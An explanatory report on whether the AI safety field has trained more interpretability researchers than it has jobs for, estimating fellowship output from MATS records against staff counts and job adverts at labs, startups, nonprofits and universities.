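# The job market for AI safety researchers trained in interpretability

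## What interpretability training is and what a surplus would mean

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. One branch of it, interpretability, tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network until it performs well. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so its developers can use it without knowing how it arrives at an answer.

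Many people enter AI safety through fellowships, which are funded, mentored research programmes, usually about three months long. For several years interpretability was the most common subject in them. *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), by Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, calls the subject unusually easy to learn alone, since there is plenty of teaching material, experiments need little computing power and results come back fast. A subject that is easy to enter can end up with more researchers than jobs. There are three worries about interpretability: that trained people cannot find work, that they have to change field against their wishes, and that standards have slipped.

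### What interpretability researchers do

Much of the work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the components and algorithms inside a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. Some researchers instead start from a human concept, such as deception, and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it.

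A small experiment illustrates interpretability research. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the language model Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a test of whether the model reaches 8 by way of the concept of a spider. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. They then looked for these patterns at successive layers, the stages through which the network processes text, and saw the "spider" pattern become active partway through.

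That alone is a correlation, since the pattern could be a by-product of a calculation elsewhere in the network. So the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. If the pattern had been a by-product, the answer would have stayed at 8. They also swapped "France" for "China" in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The same edit changed all four answers correctly, which makes it hard to argue that the swap only disturbed one memorised phrase.

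Nanda says that working out what is going on and what to try next often takes more than half of a project. He advises beginners to make a new plot every few minutes and to change approach after two hours without learning anything. Once researchers have a hunch, their job is to try to disprove it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers needed a few hours to understand the mechanisms they had found behind even a single prompt of a few dozen words. There is little room for people who only theorise. Anthropic's advert *Research Scientist, Interpretability* says that every team member writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results.

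Job counts depend on where the field's boundary is drawn, and that boundary is blurry. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers use the term "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently, and Nanda prefers a broad definition that includes much more than reverse engineering. Someone who builds a lie detector from a model's internal activity works in interpretability under a broad definition, but may not work in mechanistic interpretability under a narrow one. The broader term is safer for a headcount, provided the same definition applies to the people trained and the positions open to them.

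### From introductory course to job

People usually start with a course or self-study. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in machine learning for AI safety. Its ninth round runs from 5 October to 6 November 2026, according to the *ARENA 9.0 call for applicants*. The timetable in the *ARENA 7.0 impact report* includes a block on mechanistic interpretability and transformers, the network design behind current language models. *Announcing TARA* describes a programme for the Asia-Pacific region in which people with full-time jobs can study parts of the same curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks. People count as interpretability-trained only if their main research project in a fellowship was on interpretability, so these courses alone are not enough.

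The next step is a fellowship. MATS is the largest and has published the most data; its participants are called "scholars" or "fellows". Each joins a stream, a group led by a mentor or mentoring team who sets its subject and selects its applicants. Nanda, who runs a stream, describes several months of full-time work with weekly check-ins, ending in a paper written by the fellow. LASR Labs, Pivotal and PIBBSS also run programmes that include interpretability projects. Because mentors bring their own subjects, the number of people trained in interpretability each year depends heavily on how many interpretability mentors a programme takes on, and only partly on what applicants want.

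A mentor can also help with the job search. Nanda writes that hiring managers mostly discount references from people they do not know, but a fellowship mentor often knows the people who are hiring.

Four kinds of employer hire interpretability researchers, and all four appear among the affiliations of Sharkey and colleagues:

- Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
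- Nonprofits, such as FAR AI and EleutherAI.
- Startups, such as Goodfire, which builds its business on interpretability.
- Universities, among them MIT, Northeastern and Tel Aviv.

The UK government's AI Security Institute does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Some former fellows continue as independent researchers, living on grants or savings.

Philanthropy pays for much of the early part of the route into the field. The most prominent funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It recommended a grant of £817,200 (about $1 million) to ARENA, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program* (2025). Nanda also points newcomers to the same funder's grants for individuals who are changing career. Later in the route, labs and startups pay salaries from revenue and investment, and universities pay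 them from research grants and their own budgets. Only the nonprofits depend mainly on donors. A philanthropic funder can therefore increase the number of trained people quite quickly without creating any openings at labs, and nothing in this arrangement keeps the number of openings in line with the number of trained people.

### Which skills transfer

Some of what a fellow learns has little use outside interpretability. Nanda lists the techniques that a beginner should understand well enough to code on a small model, with help from AI tools and tutorials if needed. In activation patching, the researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Linear probes are simple classifiers that test for a concept in that activity, and sparse autoencoders are small networks that split it into more readable parts. Researchers also collect the text that a given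 component responds to most strongly. These skills can lose value even inside the field. By September 2025, Nanda thought that incremental research on sparse autoencoders was at "the tail end of a fad".

The rest is ordinary machine learning: programming in Python, building a transformer, designing controlled experiments, debugging and writing up results. The overlap is clearest in engineering. The projects in Anthropic's advert *Research Engineer, Interpretability* include moving petabytes of model activity through a data pipeline and spreading training over many graphics processors. Another of Anthropic's machine learning adverts lists graphics processors, transformer language models and large-scale systems, and most of that advert would be familiar to someone who had done the interpretability projects.

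A fellow may have transferable skills but still not be good enough at them to be hired. Nanda warns that a self-taught grounding often suffices for academic labs, but most industry labs set a much higher bar for engineering because their researchers share a large, complicated codebase.

How a surplus of interpretability researchers would show up depends on how well their skills transfer. If the training were useless elsewhere, surplus researchers would be out of work, and a survey could count them. If it transfers well, they take jobs in other areas of AI safety or in commercial machine learning, so low unemployment does not by itself rule out a surplus.

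### What counts as oversupply

Oversupply means that more qualified people are seeking interpretability positions than there are openings, at current pay and over a stated period. A position is a job that exists, filled or not. An opening is a position that an outsider can apply for now. Over one year, there is oversupply if

people still searching from earlier years + new qualified entrants > openings during the year

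and, leaving aside vacancies carried over from the year before,

openings during the year = newly created positions + positions left by people who quit the field.

Moves between interpretability employers don't change the number of openings, since each fills one and creates another. Entrants include every qualified applicant, so a physicist with a doctorate or an experienced software engineer competes for the same openings as a former fellow.

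Whether a field has a surplus depends on how many qualified people are looking for work and how many jobs are open, not on how many people it employs. Suppose a field employs 300 people full time, 30 of them leave each year, and 80 qualified people are looking for work. If the field stays the same size, it has 30 openings, and 50 people go without a job. If employers also create 90 new positions that year, it has 120 openings and cannot fill 40 of them. So a tiny field can be short of people if it doubles every year, and a large one can have too many job seekers if it has stopped growing.

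The definition specifies pay because a higher salary draws in applicants from other fields and a lower one sends some of them away. It specifies a period because fellows finish in cohorts. The *ARENA 7.0 impact report* records that 24 participants were applying or planned to apply for full-time positions in technical AI safety when the program ended. They were on a general course, not an interpretability fellowship, and a count taken on closing day is almost no help in estimating how many of them would still be looking a year later.

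"Qualified" is the hardest word to define. If only people with jobs count as qualified, a surplus is impossible by definition. The standard has to be something other than being hired, such as a completed research project or a mentor's assessment, and any estimate of the surplus will depend on which one is used.

### How to test the three claimed effects

Unemployment is the simplest to define. It would point to a surplus if, say a year after the fellowship, interpretability-trained people were clearly more likely to be looking for a job and without paid work than fellows from the same cohorts who studied other subjects. If the share were high in both groups, the problem would lie with AI safety hiring in general. Low and similar shares would count against a surplus, as long as the researchers running the survey had traced the people who did not answer, who may well be the ones doing badly.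 Independent researchers count as unemployed if they are living on savings after twenty rejections, but not if they turned down a job and have a grant.

A forced pivot happens when a person wants to stay in interpretability but leaves because they can't find a position. Career histories would confirm the claim that this is happening if a substantial number of leavers had applied for interpretability positions, failed to get one, and left reluctantly. They would refute it if most leavers had an interpretability offer or no longer wanted the work. A change of job title alone doesn't show that a pivot was forced. For example, *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* gives a research reason for the move, which is that mechanistic work studies individual transformers while real AI systems add more and more parts around them. That move also stays within interpretability. Stated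 motives are still weak evidence, since people who have just been rejected may play down how much they wanted to stay. It helps to know whether their doubts about the field began before or after they applied.

A surplus of applicants should by itself raise entry standards, because mentors and employers can be choosier. The claim that standards have fallen would therefore need another explanation, such as fellowships expanding faster than the supply of strong applicants. The test of the claim is whether later cohorts of entrants do worse than earlier ones on the same measure, such as an unchanged programming test. Acceptance rates are not enough, because a programme can reject a larger share of its applicants every year just because more weak ones apply. Fellowship admissions and hiring need separate tests, because a programme could lower its entry standards in the same year that a lab raised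 its own.

All of these tests can mislead if they lump together people at different levels of experience, because hundreds of beginners may compete for a few junior openings while senior ones stay empty for months. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, describes interpretability growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, so very few people can have long experience in it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that in a field growing this fast, some people become leading figures remarkably early. But Anthropic asks its interpretability engineers for five to ten or more years of software experience, which a three-month fellowship cannot supply.

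A shortage of senior researchers can cause a surplus of junior ones. Junior researchers need supervision, so a team that cannot find a senior researcher to lead a project may not hire the juniors who would have worked on it. Training more beginners would then increase the number of juniors looking for work without filling the senior vacancies.

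## Programme records: how many people were trained in interpretability

Any estimate of how many people have been trained in interpretability has to start with MATS's records. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS said it had supported 446 fellows over four years. That total covers every subject, including AI policy. The interpretability share has to be worked out cohort by cohort, from figures that cover talks in one cohort, mentors' subjects in another, and shortlisted applicants in a third.

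### From talks to people

The best-documented cohort is that of winter 2023-24. It had 63 scholars, who ended the programme with ten-minute talks on their research. Interpretability featured in 52% of the talks and mechanistic interpretability in 37%. If the talks are representative of the scholars, then

0.52 × 63 ≈ 33 people worked on interpretability, and

0.37 × 63 ≈ 23 people worked on mechanistic interpretability.

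The assumption could make the count too low or too high. Neel Nanda's scholars worked in pairs, and if a pair gave one talk together, counting talks misses a person. A talk can also feature interpretability when the project was mainly about something else. MATS later classified 44% of the cohort's research as interpretability, which gives 28 people instead of 33. An estimate of 28 to 33 people therefore seems fair for interpretability in the broad sense, with about 23 of them in the mechanistic branch.

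Nanda alone supervised 10 of the 63 scholars, about a third of the interpretability group. When a few mentors train such a large share of the group, the number trained each year can drop noticeably if one of them takes fewer scholars.

### How the share changed

Interpretability had been less prominent six months earlier. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported that a fifth of the final projects in the summer 2023 cohort involved mechanistic interpretability, while a third involved evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do. A fifth of the 60 scholars is 12 people. The number working on interpretability in the broader sense was therefore at least 12, and about 17 if the ratio of broad to mechanistic work was the same as in the following winter (52 to 37).

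The winter 2022-23 cohort is harder to estimate because MATS doesn't break down its 58 fellows by subject, though it mentions a study group on mechanistic interpretability. If the share trained in interpretability was between 20% and 44%, as in the next two cohorts, it would be 12 to 26 people.

In 2024 MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and chose to take fewer mentors in that field, to make room for evaluations, oversight and control. It planned to cut interpretability from 44% to 35% of scholars' research that summer, but it also grew to about 90 scholars, so the smaller share still came to about 32 people.

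The headcount fell in the next cohort, winter 2024-25, when 18 of the 77 MATS scholars (23%) had interpretability mentors. MATS had volunteers to supervise more, but it accepted only 7 of the 24 mentor applicants who worked on interpretability, compared with 11 of the 18 in oversight and control.

Simple hostility to interpretability is an unlikely explanation, given how MATS selected mentors. Six of the twelve outside advisers who rated the prospective mentors worked on interpretability themselves. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, then chose among those between 5 and 7 partly to widen the range of subjects. This put interpretability mentors with middling ratings at a disadvantage, because the subject already had plenty of mentors.

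The 7 accepted mentors took 18 scholars, or about 2.6 each. At that ratio, all 24 mentors who applied could have supervised around 60. So the number of people trained in interpretability that winter depended on how MATS divided its places.

MATS reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors for summer 2025, again without a breakdown by subject. Its current tracks can't be used to estimate one either, because interpretability is not a separate track. If the share of fellows working on interpretability was between the previous winter's 23% and the 35% planned for summer 2024, the number was 23 to 34.

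Even less information is available for winter 2025-26. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, an advert for Nanda's stream, gives a planned size of about 8 people for the research phase from January to March 2026. The whole cohort probably had between 98 fellows, as in summer 2025, and 120, as in summer 2026. Applying the same two shares gives an estimate of 23 to 42 interpretability fellows.

### Summer 2026: from shortlist to cohort

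For the summer 2026 MATS cohort, applicants who got through the early rounds applied to particular streams, and each stream ranked the people it wanted. MATS made offers to those at the top of the rankings and put the others on a waiting list.

According to MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, eight interpretability streams ranked 41 people between them. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 126 of the 189 ranked applicants across all subjects, or two thirds, received offers. On the Empirical track, which included the interpretability streams, 107 of 147 did, or 73%. Applying these rates to the 41 would give about 27 to 30 offers.

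Nanda's stream is not included in the 41 because he runs his own selection process in parallel (MATS, 2026). If he took about 8 people, as he planned to in the winter, the total rises to between 35 and 38.

This estimate could be too high, because some of the 41 may have gone to a stream in another subject that also ranked them, and one of the eight streams works on AI control as well as interpretability. It could also be too low, because streams outside the Empirical track may have done interpretability research that the analysis missed. A range of 25 to 40, out of about 120 fellows, leaves some room for these errors.

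| MATS cohort | All fellows | Interpretability fellows | Basis for the interpretability figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022-23 | 58 | 12–26 | Assumed share of 20–44% |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 12–17 | A fifth of projects mechanistic, scaled up for the broad definition |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 28–33 | 44% of research, 52% of talks |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 27–36 | Planned share of 35%, give or take five points |
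| Winter 2024-25 | 77 | 18 | Scholars with interpretability mentors |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 23–34 | Assumed share of 23–35% |
| Winter 2025-26 | 98–120 (assumed) | 23–42 | Assumed share of 23–35% |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | 25–40 | Shortlist, offer rate and Nanda's stream |

As the last column shows, only the figures for winter 2023-24 and winter 2024-25 come from a direct classification of the whole cohort's research or mentors. For three of the eight cohorts, the share is an assumption based on neighbouring cohorts.

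### From fellowship places to people

The ranges add up to between 168 and 246 interpretability places at MATS. If mechanistic interpretability always made up the same share of these places as in winter 2023-24, it accounted for about 120 to 175 of them.

Some people attend more than once, so the number of places filled is higher than the number of people trained. It is unclear whether MATS's own total allows for this. The six cohorts from winter 2022-23 to summer 2025 add up to 446, the same number as in the call for applicants. This suggests that MATS added up its cohorts, which would count a returning fellow twice. But the match may be a coincidence, because one of the six figures is approximate and the sum leaves out two earlier cohorts (the summer 2023 cohort was the programme's fourth). MATS may have included those two and counted each returning fellow once.

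The extension phase creates another risk of double counting. Fellows can apply to continue their research for 6 to 12 months after the main programme, and MATS says it has recently accepted roughly 80% of those who apply. The count should include each of these fellows only once.

Double counting is more of a problem when totals combine several programmes. MATS's *Can Rager* profiles a physics graduate who moved into interpretability through ARENA and AI Safety Camp and then took part in MATS in summer 2024. Adding up the three programmes' participant lists would count him three times.

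Alumni surveys could show how often people do several fellowships. For MATS alone, deducting 5% to 10% for people with more than one interpretability project seems reasonable, though this is a guess. Taking 10% off the low total and 5% off the high one leaves about 150 to 235 people.

### What to leave out

The estimate would be much larger if it included people who had only taken a course at ARENA or TARA. It also leaves out some people who started at MATS, because it counts only those who completed a fellowship project. In winter 2023-24, Nanda accepted 30 people into a month of online training, which included lectures, paper discussions and a two-week research sprint. He then took 10 of them into the main programme. Two years later, he planned to pay about 32 people for five weeks of online training and research before choosing 8 of them. Counting everyone who started would have made his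 stream three or four times as large.

This count includes only people who completed a project, because a completed project gives employers something to judge and gives the count a fixed boundary. The rule is somewhat harsh, since someone who spent five weeks on interpretability with Nanda's guidance may be better prepared than someone who struggled through a full project with a mentor who was rarely available.

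### Other fellowships and the yearly total

Besides MATS and the other independent programmes, companies have begun to run fellowships. Goodfire (2025), the interpretability startup, announced that it would take "several" research and engineering fellows that autumn to work full time alongside senior staff in its San Francisco office. It was especially interested in strong engineers who wanted to move into interpretability, and offered exceptional fellows a chance at permanent research positions. Such a fellowship is partly a long job interview. When a fellow is hired permanently, the number of trained people and the number of filled positions both rise, which does not happen when an independent programme trains someone.

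Any total for all fellowships needs an assumption about how large the others are compared with MATS. If the others together have trained between a quarter and three quarters as many interpretability researchers as MATS, excluding people who also went through MATS, the total is about 190 to 410. The upper end is particularly uncertain because the smaller programmes combined could match or exceed MATS, the largest.

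The yearly number is easier to follow at MATS, which ran two cohorts a year until 2026:

- The winter 2023-24 and summer 2024 cohorts had about 55 to 69 interpretability fellows.
- The winter 2024-25 and summer 2025 cohorts had about 41 to 52.
- The winter 2025-26 and summer 2026 cohorts had about 48 to 82.

MATS grew from 63 fellows in winter 2023-24 to about 120 in summer 2026, but the number of people it trains in interpretability has probably grown much less, and may not have grown at all. The latest range is wide enough to include an increase of about a third, but there is no sign of a large increase. With the same allowance for other programmes, all fellowships together now train roughly 60 to 145 people in interpretability a year.

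The supply of people trained in interpretability may soon grow because MATS is moving to three cohorts a year. It opened its first autumn cohort on 28 September 2026, and the next cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027. If every cohort has around 120 fellows and interpretability keeps its share from summer 2026, MATS alone will train 75 to 120 people in the subject each year. The increase would come from the extra cohort, not from a renewed preference for interpretability.

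Not all of these people look for a job as soon as they finish. Almost half of the winter 2023-24 scholars, across all subjects, were students, and many of them had degrees to go back to. Others stay on for the extension phase. A fellow who finished the main programme in August 2026 and took a 12-month extension might not need a job until the second half of 2027. In a given year, there can therefore be far fewer new job seekers than people who completed a project, and some of those job seekers will come from earlier cohorts.

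### Researchers outside the fellowship records

Doctoral students are the largest easily identified group missing from these records. Sharkey and colleagues include interpretability researchers at Harvard, King's College London and Imperial College London, as well as the universities already mentioned, but their author list doesn't show how many students are learning to do this work. These students matter for the job market because several years of research gives them much more experience than a fellowship does.

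Adding all university researchers to the fellowship total would count some people twice. In winter 2023-24, 28% of MATS scholars across all subjects had a doctorate or were studying for one. Some university researchers also train others. Stephen Casper of MIT, for example, was a mentor for that cohort.

Self-taught researchers are even harder to count, because people can download a small model and start experimenting without registering anywhere. The application process also produces a good deal of unsupervised research. Nanda asked applicants for his early 2026 stream to spend 12 to 20 hours on a research task and write up the results, so even the rejected applicants who did this had completed a small research project. Outside his stream, 604 people applied to at least one interpretability stream for summer 2026. Most of them may not be good enough to be hired, but a modest fraction would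 match the number of fellows trained that summer.

Fellowships also recruit from this group. In a MATS survey of its winter 2023-24 scholars, 24% said that without the programme they would most likely have done independent alignment research without a mentor. The survey covered scholars in every subject, so the figure for interpretability could be different. But some people who appear in fellowship records for the first time were already doing research, or would have done it anyway. Adding fellowship places makes these people easier to count and probably better trained, but the number of people who want interpretability jobs rises by less than the number of places.

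## Staff counts and job adverts: how many positions exist

Fellowship programmes publish their cohort sizes, but employers rarely publish the size of their interpretability teams. Anthropic's team page, for example, lists 35 interpretability articles but gives no headcount. Researchers therefore have to count positions from outsiders' estimates of staff and openings from job adverts, some of which do not correspond to an actual vacancy.

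### McAleese's count of the field

Stephen McAleese has counted the people working in AI safety organisation by organisation. His September 2025 update lists 70 technical organisations, three of them closed, with an estimate of each one's staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count part-timers as fractions of a full-time worker. His total for technical AI safety is about 600, twice his 2022 estimate of 300. Two versions of the list give slightly different totals, 620 and 604.

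Interpretability is one of the three largest categories. The organisations listed under it have 122 FTEs in total, about a fifth of the field. Anthropic has 40 of them. Three startups have 38 (Goodfire 29, Tilde 5 and Guide Labs 4), and four nonprofit research groups have 27 (Transluce 15, Timaeus 8, Simplex 2 and Decode Research 2). The remaining 17 are in two university groups, David Bau's at Northeastern with 12 and Max Tegmark's at MIT with 5.

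McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and then visited their websites. He used each organisation's team page, LinkedIn presence and research output to make what he calls an intuitive guess at staff numbers. For the big companies, he based his estimates on research agendas and papers.

The count of 122 leaves out many interpretability researchers because McAleese gave each organisation a single category. Google DeepMind has an interpretability team but is listed under miscellaneous research. OpenAI and EleutherAI are under language model safety, and the UK's AI Security Institute is under evaluations. The list also omits academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety. An academic in the field who commented on the count expected these omissions to outweigh any overcounting.

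The list also overcounts in places. Startup staff counts include people in sales and operations, and Anthropic's 40 may include safety researchers who do no interpretability, since the company has only one entry on the list.

McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year is less reliable than his total. He fitted an exponential curve to yearly staff numbers from 2010 to 2025, but he didn't have historical figures for each organisation, so he assumed that each had its 2025 staff from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers, for example, are all counted from 2010. The curve therefore includes growth from new organisations but not from hiring at existing ones. The assumption also inflates the staff numbers for the early years, which lowers the estimated growth rate.

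His two direct estimates, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of about 26% a year. That figure overstates growth because the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed.

The total may also be too low. McAleese's newer figures for past years are well above his older ones, so one commenter inferred that he could be undercounting the present by 50% to 100%. The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it comes from the new assumption about founding years and not from finding more people.

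### Interpretability positions by employer

Anthropic probably has the largest interpretability team. The whole company grew from roughly 300 employees in December 2023 to about 3,000 in May 2026, or about 160% a year, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for The Information. The interpretability team has probably grown more slowly, since most of the company's recent openings are outside research. If the team has grown by 0% to 100% since McAleese's count, it now has 40 to 80 people.

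The only staff counts for Google DeepMind cover safety as a whole. McAleese put its technical safety staff at 30, and a commenter thought the safety team had more than 40. If a quarter to a half of them work on interpretability, the interpretability team has about 8 to 20 people. Its applied interpretability subteam, which uses a model's internal activity to make deployed systems safer, planned to start in 2025 with its leader and one new hire. The wider interpretability team has since taken on a good deal of work outside mechanistic interpretability, so even an insider's count would depend on how interpretability is defined.

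OpenAI had 15 technical safety staff in McAleese's list. The company has an interpretability team, but its size is unknown. A guess is 5 to 15 people.

These lab figures could all be too low. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writes that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would carry perhaps 200 to 400 passengers. McAleese's figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta add up to only 90. Olson's comparison is a figure of speech and covers safety work of every kind, but it is a reason to keep the upper ends of the ranges high.

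Goodfire's positions are easier to count because nearly all its work is related to interpretability. TrueUp, a site that tracks technology companies, listed 40 employees in June 2026, compared with McAleese's figure of 29 the previous September. Simplify, a job site, lists 51 to 200. The company raised $150 million in February (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*, 2026), so it can afford to hire. If it has 40 to 60 staff and 60% to 80% of them are researchers or engineers, it has about 25 to 50 technical positions.

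| Employer | Latest count of interpretability staff | Estimate for October 2026 (no published source) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 (McAleese, September 2025) | 40–80 |
| Google DeepMind | None; 30 in all technical safety (McAleese, September 2025) | 8–20 |
| OpenAI | None; 15 in all technical safety (McAleese, September 2025) | 5–15 |
| Goodfire | 40, all staff (TrueUp, June 2026) | 25–50 |
| Other startups | 9 at two companies (McAleese, September 2025) | 10–20 |
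| Nonprofits | 27 at four organisations (McAleese, September 2025) | 30–50 |
| UK AI Security Institute | None; 50 in all technical safety (McAleese, September 2025) | 3–10 |
| University groups | 17 in two groups (McAleese, September 2025) | 30–80 |
| Total | | 151–325 |

The university row is the least certain. Two groups are clearly too few, given how many universities appear among the affiliations of Sharkey and colleagues, but nobody has published a list of the others. Many people in these groups are doctoral students, whose places are as much training as employment. Without the universities, the total is about 120 to 245.

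### What job adverts show

Job adverts have an advantage over staff counts because employers publish them. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed the careers pages of the leading labs in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, a research institute. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, at 31% and 28% respectively, and its share had grown sharply over the year.

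The percentages imply that OpenAI was advertising roughly 50 research roles. Its 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its listed roles, so it had about 700 openings in all, and 7% of those were in research. The 50 cover every research subject, including work that has nothing to do with safety.

An earlier count was much smaller. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* sorts every open role at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by function, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The newsletter's writer then questioned most of the findings. OpenAI had only 7 research postings, spread over 10 named research teams. Anthropic had 3 roles in interpretability, or 0.4% of the 708.

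OpenAI may have advertised more research jobs between the two counts, but a change from 7 to about 50 suggests that the counts also used different definitions of "research". The newsletter's figures for sales are also higher, at around 40% for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even a count of adverts therefore depends on how someone sorts the job titles. The newsletter writer also points out that OpenAI might have posted few research jobs because its teams were full or it was recruiting privately, which would have opposite implications for a job seeker.

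By April 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* listed three interpretability titles: research scientist, research engineer and research manager. The company explains in Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* that it has no research manager position open, though it is hiring research scientists and engineers.

The other adverts differ a lot in how accessible they are to a former fellow:

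| Advert | When listed | Yearly pay | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research scientist | March 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 | A strong research record in any field and some interpretability work |
| Anthropic, infrastructure engineer | August 2026 | $320,000–$485,000 | Significant experience of building secure, large-scale software systems |
| OpenAI, interpretability researcher | June 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | A doctorate or research experience, and at least two years of research engineering |

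A fellowship project could count as the interpretability work for the first of these jobs. But Anthropic also asks applicants to link to their publications, and directs people without publications to the engineering advert. The requirements in OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* would rule out many people who started a fellowship straight after university.

Fellows have the least advantage in the infrastructure job. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability* requires no research experience. The person hired will manage petabytes of research data, schedule work on large groups of processors and build secure environments where researchers can experiment on frontier models. It belongs in the count of interpretability positions, but someone from a cloud computing company may be much better qualified for it than someone who has spent three months on an interpretability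 paper.

Only two of the 17 openings that TrueUp counted at Goodfire in June 2026 were in research. The others included two in AI, four in software engineering and four in marketing. Goodfire requires all staff to work from its San Francisco office five days a week, according to its *Join us in shaping the future of AI*.

Few adverts of any kind are suitable for beginners. A tally of the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, found 72 research and engineering roles in AI safety in May 2023, of which only 28 were entry-level jobs in the United States. The tally is more than three years old and covers all of AI safety, so it is a poor guide to the number of junior interpretability jobs today.

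### Why an advert may lead to no hires or ten

The number of job adverts can differ from the number of positions. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a lab might hire one person, ten people or nobody from a "Research Engineer" listing.

Some adverts lead to no hires because no job exists. Anthropic's search for an interpretability manager is one example. Another is Goodfire's *General Interest* advert, which invites people who don't see a suitable role to send their details in case one comes up. In the 80,000 Hours tally, 6 of the 72 research and engineering listings were expressions of interest of this kind. An employer may also advertise a real job and then fill it internally, or lose the budget for it.

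Other adverts stay up for years while the employer hires people one after another. Anthropic advertised for an interpretability research engineer in April 2024, and the same title was on its careers page two years later. OpenAI's June 2025 advert for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Interpretability* is nearly identical to its 2026 advert. Goodfire's *Research Scientist* advert was online in April 2026, and a copy on an investor's job board is marked as more than six months old.

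An advert that stays up for two years looks the same whether the team is growing steadily, can't find anyone good enough, or only wants to hear from exceptional people.

Suppose a team grows from 40 to 60 people in a year and recruits all 20 through two standing adverts. Its careers page lists two jobs throughout, and would still list two if the team stopped growing but left the adverts up. Counting adverts could therefore miss most of a hiring boom and would be slow to show a freeze.

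Counting adverts is also less reliable because some jobs never appear on a careers page. A lab can create a position for a researcher it already knows, and Goodfire's fellowship can lead to a permanent research job. Adverts show which employers are hiring and what they ask for. A better way to estimate the yearly number of openings is to start from the number of staff and work out how many positions growth and departures would create.

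### New positions against new fellows

For technical AI safety as a whole, McAleese's figures give

0.21 × 600 ≈ 125 new positions a year.

One MATS cohort has about 120 fellows, and MATS is moving to three cohorts a year. On these numbers, MATS alone would train almost three people for every new position in the field.

The real ratio is probably less alarming. If 10% of technical staff leave the field each year, that opens another 60 positions, for a total of about 185. If the true count is also 50% to 100% higher than McAleese's, the total is between 280 and 370, which is close to the 360 fellows in three MATS cohorts. Some of those 360 work on policy or go back to a degree, and won't apply for technical jobs that year.

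Other corrections make the ratio worse for fellows, because MATS is only one fellowship and many technical safety jobs go to people who never did one. There are so many adjustments of similar size that comparing 125 positions with 120 fellows can't settle whether there is a surplus, though it is a reason to look more closely.

### The comparison for interpretability

The same calculation works for interpretability, with two steps added to allow for outside hires and for fellows who return to study:

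openings for fellows = positions × (growth rate + departure rate) × share of openings that go to fellows

fellows looking = people trained in a year × share who look for an interpretability job that year

The count includes only the 120 to 245 positions outside universities. Fellows who return to a doctorate are not looking for a job, so their doctoral places shouldn't count as openings.

McAleese's 21% is a reasonable low figure for growth. The high figure is 60%, a little above Goodfire's pace. Goodfire went from 29 to 40 people in nine months, equivalent to about 54% a year, although the two headcounts come from different sources. The figure for departures from the field, 5% to 10% a year, is a guess.

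Outside hires seem to be common. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no previous experience in machine learning, according to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, and most early members of its interpretability team came from other careers, such as physics, neuroscience and software engineering. Some of them may have done a fellowship before joining. To allow for this, the estimated share of openings that go to people without a fellowship is 30% to 60%.

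Fellowships together train roughly 60 to 145 people in interpretability a year. Almost half of the scholars in one MATS cohort, across all subjects, were students. Some of those students were probably about to graduate, so the assumed share of trainees looking for a job is 50% to 75%.

| | Few openings, many fellows | Middle values | Many openings, few fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions outside universities | 120 | 180 | 245 |
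| Growth per year | 21% | 35% | 60% |
| Departures per year | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| All openings | 31 | 77 | 172 |
| Share going to outside hires | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Openings for fellows | 12 | 39 | 120 |
| People trained per year | 145 | 100 | 60 |
| Share looking for a job | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Fellows looking | 109 | 60 | 30 |
| Result | About 95 fellows without a job in interpretability | About 20 fellows without a job in interpretability | About 90 openings unfilled by fellows |

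The two outer columns are unlikely, since each needs every input to be at the end of its range. With the middle values, about a third of the fellows who look for an interpretability job in a given year don't get one. Most of the inputs are estimates, and plausible changes to a few of them would remove this moderate surplus of candidates.

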